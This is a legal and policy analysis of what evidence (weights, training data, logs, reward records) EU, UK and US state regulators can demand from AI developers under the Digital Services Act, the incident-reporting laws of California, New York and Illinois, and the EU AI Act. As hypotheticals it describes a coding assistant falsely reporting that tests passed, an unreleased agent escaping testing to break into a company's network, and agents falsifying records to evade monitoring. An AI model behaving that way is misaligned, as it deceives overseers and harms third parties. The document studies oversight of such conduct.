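The European Commission opened its own Grok case against X on 26 January 2026 under the Digital Services Act, whose strictest rules cover platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Their operators must assess and reduce "systemic risks", including the spread of illegal content, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*. The duty covers Grok because X built the chatbot into its platform.

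The Commission can require such a company to explain the design, logic and testing of its algorithms, and can order access to its databases and algorithms to monitor compliance. It can also inspect premises and interview people who consent. The maximum fine for breaking the law is 6% of worldwide turnover. The Commission ordered X to keep its Grok records before opening the case.

The phrase "access to algorithms" gives a stronger basis for demanding a model than anything in the British Act. A lawyer could argue that an algorithm is the method and the weights are only its product, but the Commission could answer that the weights determine how Grok behaves, so nobody can check its behaviour without them. Training data held in a database would be even easier to demand. Like Ofcom, though, the Commission would have to connect the demand to X's duties as a platform. It is not publicly known to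 have taken Grok's weights.

### Failures that none of these laws reaches

All three laws give regulators some power over Grok because it made illegal images of identifiable people on a very large platform. Most failures that worry AI researchers do not fit that description.

In a hypothetical case, a developer sells a coding assistant directly to engineering firms. After an update, the assistant starts reporting that its code has passed tests it never ran, and one firm loses a month's work. The most likely explanation is that reinforcement learning rewarded the assistant for reporting success. The training environments and reward records could confirm this, but Ofcom, data protection authorities and the Commission under the Digital Services Act would have no good legal reason to ask for them. The developer trained the assistant on artificial programming tasks that contained no personal data,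 the assistant's false reports are not illegal content, and no large platform is involved. In the EU, the firm would have to rely on the AI Act, whose powers might not extend that far.

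## Incident reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois

Laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers of the most powerful AI models to report certain serious incidents. They apply to these developers directly, whether or not a chatbot searches the web or a dataset contains personal information. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027. None of the three gives officials access to a model's weights, training data or logs. To get those, a state would have to use its attorney general's older subpoena power.

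### The bill that California's governor vetoed

California's *SB 1047*, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had 72 hours to report any "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the attorney general. The term covered events that demonstrably increased the risk of mass casualties or similarly grave harm, even if no harm had occurred yet. Examples included the theft of a model's weights, the failure of critical safety controls, and a model acting without a user's request.

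SB 1047 would also have improved the evidence available after an accident. Developers would have had to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and keep the records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. They would also have had to take reasonable care to make a model's actions traceable to that model. Traceability would have helped an investigator establish which model had attacked a network, but not whether its training had caused the attack.

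From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked each developer every year, with access to unredacted materials "as necessary". The developer would have published a redacted version of the auditor's report and shown the attorney general the full version on request.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold but places much lighter requirements on developers. The final law does not require audits. A July 2025 draft would have required them annually from 2030, a delay meant to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53*.

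### What counts as an incident in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These "frontier developers" must report every "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

| Type of incident | Words of the law | What has to happen |
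|---|---|---|
| Compromised weights | "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" | Somebody steals, changes or gets into the weights, and this results in death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophe | "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | A disaster on the scale the law defines as catastrophic |
| Loss of control | "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | The developer or user loses control of the model, and somebody dies or gets hurt |
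| Deception | "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" | The model deceives its own developer in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk; no injury is necessary |

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping somebody make or release a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

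Under the injury conditions, if a foreign intelligence service stole a frontier model's weights, SB 53 would not require the developer to tell California until someone was hurt. SB 1047 would probably have required a report within 72 hours. SB 53's whistleblower chapter uses a broader definition, covering compromised weights that lead only to property damage, but this definition just helps determine which employees the chapter protects.

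Under SB 53, developers do not have to report deception that happens in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". This exclusion is sensible because developers regularly build tests that tempt a model to switch off its monitoring, and they should not have to report each case where a model does so. But it should not cover every test. If a model falsifies its activity records during an ordinary coding test, which was not designed to elicit deception, the developer may have to report it. The developer could still argue that the episode did not materially increase catastrophic risk. SB 53 doesn't specify how to measure such an increase, and the developer makes the first judgement.

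### What a report contains

Developers report to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering an incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to the state's confidential reporting portal, which members of the public can also use. The reporting form must ask for:

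- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a "short and plain statement" describing it
- whether it involved internal use of the model, meaning use inside the developer's own company

A developer can therefore comply without handing over weights, training data or logs, or explaining why the model behaved as it did. OpenAI's voluntary post-mortem on the sycophantic GPT-4o update gave far more information than SB 53 requires in a report on a fatal accident. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to. The Office of Emergency Services must review the reports, but SB 53 gives it no power to demand the evidence behind them.

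Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which the law calls "large frontier developers", must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This gives California some view of unreleased models, which China's filing system does not cover. But the summaries leave out the underlying tests, and a company that has made no assessment has no summary to send.

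Incident reports and these summaries are exempt from California's public records law. The state can share incident reports with the federal government and other agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. From 1 January 2027 it must publish an annual report with anonymised totals.

Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek in court. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. The law sets no penalty for smaller frontier developers that don't report. Large developers can also incur the penalty by making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which could include statements in an incident report.

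### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature originally passed a bill closer to SB 1047. That version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), covered incidents that showed an increased risk of critical harm, including a model acting without a user's request. Developers would have had to keep test records detailed enough for the tests to be repeated. State officials could have read a developer's safety protocol on request, with redactions only where federal law required them. The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

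Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature. She wrote in her signing memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that she had threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's. She signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

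The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains that final text. It defines a critical safety incident in the same words as California's law and requires the same four pieces of information. The main difference is that a developer has 72 hours to report, starting when it determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

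A shorter reporting deadline gives regulators more time to secure evidence before it is deleted. Suppose a developer deletes its logs after 30 days and discovers an incident ten days after it happened. If the developer reports at the deadline, California has five days left to secure the logs and New York has 17. The RAISE Act does not itself require the developer to save them. Its only record-keeping rule, which SB 53 shares, requires developers to keep for five years any information they redact from their published documents.

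The RAISE Act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to receive the reports, but gives it no express power to demand documents. Large developers must name somebody to receive officials' inquiries, though the Act doesn't require this person to answer them. The department does have a general subpoena power, which it used in 2013 to question bitcoin companies. But it holds that power as a financial regulator, and the RAISE Act doesn't mention it, so a developer would probably dispute its use here.

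The office may be able to get more by making rules. The Act allows it to consider additional reporting requirements, including "post-critical safety incident information". It could therefore require the results of the developer's own investigation, with an account of what the model's training had rewarded. A rule requiring the weights would be harder to defend, because reporting does not usually mean handing over a working model.

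The office will need staff for this work, and it made its first full-time hire in September 2026, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). It can also pass reports to other governments. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests doing this through a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

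### Illinois and its auditors

The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026 by 52–5 in the Senate and 110–0 in the House (LegiScan's *IL SB0315*). The governor signed it on 6 July (Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026)). The law, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, copies California's definition of a critical safety incident. Like New York, Illinois sets a 72-hour deadline and penalties of up to $1 million and then $3 million. Developers must send reports to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general.

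Illinois goes further by requiring audits, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls a first in the United States. From 1 January 2028, every large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor each year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result.

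The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, which checks compliance with the section of the law on safety frameworks, published reports and internal-use summaries. Whether the auditor can obtain weights or training data depends on whether they are reasonably necessary for that check. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so the auditor examines a developer's handling of incidents mainly through the promises in its framework.

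Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test each new model's hacking abilities and restrict access to unreleased weights. An auditor could reasonably ask for the test results, perhaps rerun some tests, and inspect the records of who had opened the weights, but it would have little reason to ask for the training data. If the developer had also promised to search its reinforcement-learning environments for tasks that reward deception, the auditor could ask to see those environments. Because each promise can widen what an auditor may ask for, developers have a reason to promise less about training.

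Developers can also impose security rules, such as requiring auditors to work on the premises or forbidding them to copy material or take notes. These rules are reasonable for protecting model weights, but an auditor who can't take notes on a reward function will struggle to explain a concern about it to anyone else.

State officials see less than the auditor does. The developer must send them a redacted copy of the report and keep the full version for as long as the model is deployed and for five years afterward. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version, a right that SB 1047 would have given California's attorney general. However, the Illinois law exempts from public disclosure any unredacted reports and auditors' working papers that the state obtains, which suggests that legislators expected officials to obtain them sometimes. The most obvious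 way for officials to do so would be by subpoena.

### One intrusion under three laws

Suppose a large developer is testing an unreleased coding agent in March 2027. The agent finds a way onto the internet, breaks into a freight company's network and deletes its booking records. The freight company loses $40 million, but nobody gets hurt.

The developer would probably not have to report this in any of the three states. Its weights are safe and no one was injured, which rules out two types of incident. The $40 million loss is far below the $1 billion needed for a catastrophe. The remaining type is deception, and an agent that exploited a badly configured network may not have deceived its developer.

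| What happened | California | New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| A $40 million loss, with no injury or deception | No report | No report |
| The same loss, but the agent also falsified records to get past the developer's monitoring | Report within 15 days, if this showed a materially increased catastrophic risk | Report within 72 hours, on the same condition |
| More than $1 billion in property damage | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours |
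| A $40 million loss, and a driver injured because of the missing records | Probably a report within 15 days | Probably a report within 72 hours |

If the developer discovered a reportable version at noon on Monday 1 March, its report would be due by noon on Thursday in New York and Illinois, and by 16 March in California. A fall in the freight company's share price would not count toward the $1 billion, because all three laws exclude lost equity value from property damage.

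SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would probably have covered even the mildest version, because the agent broke into the network without a user's request, and an agent that can do this to a freight company could plausibly do it to a power company. State officials would have learned of the danger before it caused a disaster. The narrower definition spares developers from reporting every odd thing a model does in testing, and spares a small office from reading those reports, but an incident that does $40 million of damage to an outside company is serious enough to report.

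### Subpoenas from attorneys general

State attorneys general can issue subpoenas, much like the FTC's civil investigative demands, even without a reportable incident, because they enforce general laws against deceptive and unlawful business practices. The subpoena in the refunds example would rest on a power like this. California decided that a real intrusion in July 2026 was not reportable under SB 53, and has used a subpoena and a lawsuit instead.

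Sections 11180 onward of California's Government Code let the heads of state departments investigate matters within their jurisdiction. As head of the Department of Justice, the attorney general can use this power to subpoena testimony, "tangible things" and any "writing". The state's Evidence Code defines a writing to include recorded symbols, however a company stores them, and that definition fits a file of model weights well. If the company refuses, the attorney general can ask a court to order compliance and punish further refusal as contempt.

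New York's attorney general can issue subpoenas under section 63(12) of the Executive Law, which covers repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in business, and under section 349 of the General Business Law, which covers deceptive practices. The developer in the freight example might argue that a single break-in is not repeated illegality, and that it deceived no consumers. Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

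Illinois has the most promising wording for a regulator who wants to examine a model. Its Consumer Fraud Act lets the attorney general examine "merchandise" as well as documents, and defines merchandise to include services and "intangibles". A commercial AI model is plausibly both. With a court's permission, the attorney general can also keep what a company hands over until the case ends, which would preserve the evidence. If a company defies a subpoena, the attorney general can ask a court to stop it from selling the merchandise involved, which is a much more serious threat to an AI developer than a $1 million penalty.

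The reporting laws can make these subpoenas easier to justify. An attorney general investigating whether the freight incident was reportable would need to know whether the agent had deceived its developer. The agent's logs and the developer's monitoring records are clearly relevant to that question, and the need to assess the catastrophic risk could justify tests of the model. Reward records are less relevant, because the duty to report depends on what the model did, not on why it did it. They would matter more in a case about whether the developer had trained the model carelessly or misled customers about its safety.

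### Federal attempts to override the state laws

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI that set up a federal task force to challenge state laws in court. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act days later (National Law Review). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, has contested every federal move of this kind since then, and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). EPIC is right that a president cannot do so alone, but a federal agency's regulation can override state law if Congress has given the agency enough authority.

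Congress can override state laws itself, but it has not agreed on how. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The draft would also write some existing federal AI programmes into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

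The draft Great American AI Act would have frozen state laws on AI development and, in exchange, required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. The exchange could be worthwhile for investigators if federal auditors could see training records and share them with the government. Otherwise, the country would lose the states' incident reports and gain little new evidence about why models fail.

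As of early December 2026, Congress has not overridden the three states' reporting laws. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the Democrats' midterm victory but thinks a federal standard could follow. OpenAI has endorsed the three states' shared approach as the basis for a de facto national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The three laws require nearly the same report, and none requires a developer to hand over its weights.

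Each law also lets a developer follow a federal reporting standard instead, once the state has approved it as at least substantially equivalent. New York would still require copies of the federal reports, and Illinois would accept only a standard that included comparable audits. If Congress froze state laws on AI development, the reporting duties could lapse for three years. The attorneys general would probably keep their subpoena powers, because these come from consumer and business laws that apply to every company.

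## The EU AI Act: do its powers reach weights and training data?

The European Commission can order the developer of a general-purpose AI model to give it access to the model's weights. In July 2026 the Commission put the words "model weights" into its own rules, whereas American, British and Chinese officials would have to argue that weights count as "property", "information" or "necessary support". The Commission's claim to raw training data is weaker. It can probably get samples and a detailed account of the rest, but no provision now in force clearly entitles it to the whole dataset used to train a model.

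The AI Office, part of the Commission, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026. National authorities supervise many of the products built on them. Marcelin (2026) calls this arrangement a hybrid model in *Enforcement of the AI Act*.

### Information, evaluation, measures and fines

Developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU must document them, even if they are based elsewhere. They have further duties if a model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, so it exceeds the EU threshold but not California's.

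The European Commission's *Article 91* sets out the power to request the documentation that the Act makes developers keep, or "any additional information" needed to assess whether they are complying. The Commission must state its purpose and specify what it wants. In *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016), the Court of Justice annulled an information request in a competition case because the Commission had explained its reasons too vaguely. A request for "all training data" with no explanation would be open to the same challenge.

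The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office conduct its own evaluation of a model when the information it received under Article 91 is not enough to assess compliance, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. In a systemic-risk investigation, the Office does not have to request information first. It must consult a board of member states' representatives before any evaluation.

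The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, which gives the AI Office a practical reason to test models as well as read about them.

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets a maximum fine of 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, both for breaking the rules and for refusing information or access. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, puts the maximum for withholding information or access at 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but Article 101 contains no such lower tier. Christoph's figures match those in Article 99(5), which concerns false information about AI systems.

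A lower maximum fine for refusing to hand over records would give developers a reason to hide evidence of a serious breach. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, 3% is €600 million and 1% is €200 million. If the maximum were 1% for refusal and 3% for the breach, the company could save up to €400 million by hiding the records. Article 101 currently sets the same maximum for both.

The AI Office called its first requests, sent on 24 August, "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In EU competition law, a company can decline a "simple request" without being fined. A developer that declines one under the AI Act could be fined, because Article 101 penalises failure to comply with a request under Article 91 and makes no exception for simple requests.

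Developers have more time to bring older models into line, generally until 2 August 2027 for those released in the EU before 2 August 2025, according to the law firm WSGR. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, so even if OpenAI had repeated its sycophantic update in autumn 2026, it could have argued that the rules did not yet apply to that model.

### What access to a model includes

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details. It took effect on 10 August, eight days after the powers themselves. To get access to a model, the Commission adopts a decision that specifies the technical means, the parts of the model it wants and a deadline. The Commission can also set a minimum speed for the model's responses, so that a developer can't obstruct a large test by running the model slowly.

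Article 2 of the regulation lists several kinds of access:

| Access named in Article 2 | What an examiner could do with it |
|---|---|
| Programming interface | Run thousands of test conversations automatically |
| Source code | Check how the software around the model filters requests and, if the decision covers training code, how it calculated rewards |
| Model weights | Compare the internals of two releases to see what training changed |
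| Hosting infrastructure | Confirm that the model under test is the one customers use |
| Inspecting and modifying the "system state" | Pause an agent during a task, alter its memory or activations, and see whether it still misbehaves |
| "All levels of access granted to employees" | Fine-tune the model, or use it without its safeguards, if employees can |

The last item could be especially useful, because auditors in the sandbagging experiments benefited from being allowed to train the model. The regulation doesn't mention training, but a developer whose engineers fine-tune the model every day would struggle to argue that examiners may not fine-tune it too.

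Access to weights doesn't necessarily include a copy. The regulation requires access "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", and an examiner can compare two versions on the developer's computers. The Commission would need a good reason to take a copy to Brussels, such as evidence that the developer was interfering with the tests.

A developer could challenge the implementing regulation, because Article 92 of the Act mentions source code but not weights, and an implementing regulation can fill in the details of a law but not extend it. The Commission has a strong answer, because Article 92 gives it access to "the model" through any appropriate technical means, and the weights are the largest part of a model. Developers have also had plenty of warning, since the March draft already listed weights (CMS, *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings*,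 2026).

The Commission may also require a developer to switch off logging of the Commission's access. Otherwise the developer could read the test questions in the logs and train its next model to pass them. But companies also use access logs to detect theft, and without them a developer could not check a disputed result or investigate a test that went wrong. Under the regulation, the Commission may require this only as far as an evaluation's integrity and confidentiality demand, and it would be wise to keep its own complete log.

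### Experts, urgent orders and secrets

The AI Office can appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation. It must consider whether they share owners, staff or money with a developer, and whether they have had a contract with one in at least the past 12 months. Such contracts don't automatically disqualify an expert, but they could complicate appointments, because the people who know most about testing frontier models have often worked with the companies that make them. METR and Redwood Research, for example, tested OpenAI's monitoring in 2026. Developers can object to an expert but cannot veto one.

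The Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, and can keep a model off the market. It needs to make only a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the Act, but there must also be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

The power to order interim measures is more open to legal challenge than the power to access weights, because it appears in the implementing regulation and not in the Act's articles on general-purpose models. The Commission could rely on *Camera Care v Commission* (1980), in which the Court of Justice found that the Commission could order interim measures in competition cases even though the relevant regulation did not mention them. It is less clear whether the Commission could use such an order to stop a developer from deleting checkpoints, because the deletion would have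 to create the urgent risk of damage that the order requires.

Experts must keep what they see confidential and maintain security procedures throughout their appointment. If the Commission proposes to fine a developer, the developer can see the evidence against it, including other companies' documents with their secrets redacted. A few named outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the unredacted versions. They must tell the Commission if they go to work for the developer, or for a competitor in the same markets, within three years. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold documents from them, presumably including a rival's weights.

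### What developers already have to say about training data

Article 53 of the Act requires developers to keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. An annex lists the minimum contents, which include where the training data came from, how the developer selected and filtered it, and how many data points it contained. The documentation must also explain the training process, the main design choices and what the model "is designed to optimise for".

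Those last words are useful for tracing a model's failure to its training. If GPT-4o had been subject to the Act, the AI Office would have had good reason under them to ask about the thumbs-up reward that OpenAI later linked to the model's flattery. But a statement that the model optimises for user satisfaction would not show how much weight that reward had relative to the others.

Developers must also publish a summary of their training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). In the official template, they name the main large public datasets they used and state whether they used customers' conversations or text from other models. Larger companies also list the top 10% of website domains by the amount of content collected.

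A newspaper can learn from such a summary that a developer copied its site, but the summary is not much help in an accident investigation. A website that contributed 250 poisoned documents would be far too small to be listed. In the bad-advice experiment, no description of the dataset would have revealed which examples did the most damage.

### Could "additional information" include the data itself?

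Ofcom and the data protection authorities could do little about the coding assistant that falsely reported passing its tests. If the model behind it counts as a systemic-risk model, the AI Office could ask whether the developer had properly assessed its tendency to deceive users.

Under Article 91, the AI Office could request the section of the training data that taught the assistant to report test results, along with the scores that false reports had received. A dataset is information in the ordinary sense. The developer would probably dispute that the data is necessary to assess compliance. It could argue that Article 55 requires it to evaluate and reduce risks, and that the Office can judge whether it has done so from the developer's risk assessment and test results.

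The Office has the better argument for a targeted request. Article 55 requires developers to assess the sources of systemic risks, including risks that come from a model's development. If rewarding a model for claiming success is a plausible source of such risk, the Office can't judge whether the developer investigated it properly without seeing some of the records. The Office could also ask for random samples to check that the documentation and public summary are accurate, much as Chinese evaluators are supposed to sample training data.

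A request for all of the model's pretraining data would be much weaker, because most of that data has nothing to do with coding tests and EU law requires the Commission to act proportionately. The Office would do better to ask the developer to search the full dataset for specified material and let officials check a sample of the results.

### Is training data an "element" of the model?

Article 2 of the implementing regulation requires developers to give access to "all the elements of the general-purpose AI model" needed for an evaluation, but it doesn't mention training data. The AI Office might argue that the phrase covers the data, because evaluations under Article 92 assess compliance or investigate systemic risk, and both can depend on what the model learned.

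I don't expect that argument to succeed, given how the Act defines a general-purpose AI model. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* reproduces the definition, which describes a model as something "trained with a large amount of data". On the ordinary meaning of those words, a developer uses the data to make the model, and the data isn't part of it. Someone who downloads an open-weight model has the whole working model without any of the training documents.

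The reference to employees' access doesn't establish a right to training data, because the regulation is about access to the model, even though an engineer may be able to open both. The list is also expressly non-exhaustive, which helps the Office use other tools to examine a model but doesn't change what it is entitled to examine.

The AI Office could reasonably respond by requesting selected data as information under Article 91, obtaining access to the weights for an evaluation under Article 92, and combining the two on the developer's computers. Examiners could then estimate which examples had influenced the false test reports, as Paulo and colleagues did for bad advice. A developer could still object to the combination, but the data request and the access to weights would each have a sound legal basis.

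### The clear right to datasets, and why it has to wait

Article 74 gives the clearest right to training data in the Act. It grants authorities "full access" to the training, validation and testing datasets used to develop a high-risk AI system, as far as they need it for their work. High-risk systems include many that help decide who gets a job, a university place or public benefits. Authorities can see source code only if it is necessary and if checks based on the data and documentation have not been enough. For general-purpose models the order is reversed, with access to code coming before access to data.

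The Article 74 right has little practical effect yet because no system is legally high-risk today. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the amendments, in effect since 27 July 2026, that postpone the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until their makers significantly change the design.

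The Omnibus also makes the AI Office the only supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with exceptions for areas such as policing, critical infrastructure and some financial services. It gives the Office the powers in Article 74. If OpenAI offered its own tool for ranking job applicants in 2028, the Office could therefore demand the tool's datasets by formal decision.

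OpenAI might hand over the examples it used to fine-tune the tool but refuse to provide the pretraining data because it collected that data for a general model. The Office could reply that the tool contains that model, so the pretraining data was also "used for the development" of the tool. On the wording alone, the Office seems right. But Article 74 limits access to what is necessary, and the Office may not need trillions of words of pretraining data to find out why the tool rejects older applicants.

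If a small German company built the same tool on OpenAI's model, it would have no pretraining data to hand over. A national authority that could not get the information it needed about the model could ask the AI Office for help. Under *Article 75, EU AI Act*, the Office must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days, but this might be an explanation of the data without any of the data itself.

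### A narrower route through the new prohibitions

Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban applies even if nobody intended a system to produce such material, as long as its "design, training, architecture" or other features make that a foreseeable result and it lacks adequate safeguards.

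Training is part of the legal test, which is unusual. If Grok produced such images again, the AI Office could explain exactly why it needed to know what images xAI had trained the model on and how xAI had trained the model to refuse. The Office supervises Grok both as xAI's product and as part of X, a very large platform.

Some of the Office's powers over AI systems are also stronger than those over models. It can enter premises in the EU, copy data, ask staff for explanations and order a company to retain evidence. It can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company cooperates. The chapter on general-purpose models has no equivalent. The Office can use information it collects about a system for any purpose under the Act, so documents about ChatGPT as a product could support a case about the model behind it.

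The developer could still argue that its filters reliably block the images. If they do, there is no violation and little reason to go through the training data.

### Checkpoints, rewards and training environments

A checkpoint consists of weights, but it isn't clear that the Commission's right to evaluate a model covers its checkpoints. A developer might argue that each checkpoint is a separate experimental model that it never released, while the Commission would argue that it is an earlier state of the model customers now use. The Commission's guidelines support its view because they treat a model's life as starting with the main pretraining run. I think the Commission would probably win if it requested a handful of checkpoints from just before and after a suspected change in behaviour, but it would have more trouble justifying a request for thousands.

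Reward records fall well within "additional information", especially if the developer's documentation describes what the model optimises for. The AI Office could ask for the reward scores to check that description.

Reinforcement-learning environments combine software with data. The software might qualify as source code under Article 2, though a developer could reply that the article covers only the code that runs the model. A request for information is again the safer choice. A training environment may not run outside the company that built it, a problem the FTC might also face. The implementing regulation helps with this by letting the Commission treat a digital document as never received if it is "inoperable or unusable", after giving the sender a chance to fix it. It is debatable whether a folder of software is a "document", but the same rule refers to "any other information", so a developer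 would take a risk by sending an environment that didn't work.

Deployment logs and system prompts are easier to request if they relate to a systemic risk, though the Office would have to protect customers' privacy.

### Models that no customer has used

The Act exempts most research. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development of AI models before a developer puts them on the market or into service. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models at this stage. A separate exemption covers models made only for scientific research, but a commercial developer could seldom rely on it for a model it plans to sell.

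The research exemption shouldn't protect the records of a model that the developer later releases. Article 53 requires documentation of the training process, which always takes place before release. If the exemption covered everything done before release, the developer would have almost nothing to document.

The Commission's powers are much harder to apply to a model that never leaves the company. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, developers must tell the Commission once they know that a model in development will be among the most advanced. Officials may therefore know that the model exists, but this doesn't give them a right to test it.

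According to the Act's recitals, which help courts interpret it, the rules for models should not apply to purely internal uses that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Suppose a developer uses an unreleased agent to write most of the code for its public chatbot. The Commission could argue that the agent is essential to the chatbot. The developer would reply that people could have written the same code, and that customers never deal with the agent. No court has decided this question.

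Article 2(8) has one exception, for testing "in real world conditions". The Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose. That definition doesn't fit an accident very well, such as an agent escaping from a test and breaking into another company. Lawyers are already disputing whether the Act covers the intrusions of summer 2026, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

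### Reporting serious incidents

Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office. The Act sets no number of days for these models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can use to show that they comply, fills in the details:

| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
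|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

The time runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer must update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. That report must analyze the root cause, including the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to those outputs.

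This is much more than the "short and plain statement" that California requires. If a released agent broke into the freight company in the earlier example and caused a $40 million loss, its developer would have to tell the AI Office within five days, even though no one was hurt. It would not have to tell California. But in the original example the agent was an unreleased model in testing, so the developer could argue that the European rules did not apply either. OpenAI did notify the EU under the Act about its agents' intrusion at Hugging Face, an AI development platform, according to a report linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

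The developer still analyzes the root cause itself, and the Code does not require it to attach the reward records or data behind its conclusions. The AI Office can request those under Article 91, and a detailed report would help the Office decide what to request.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that X signed only the Code's safety and security chapter, which contains the rules on incidents, and that Meta did not sign. Companies that don't sign must still comply with Article 55, and the Commission has said that they can expect more requests for information.

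### Could the AI Office use what it received?

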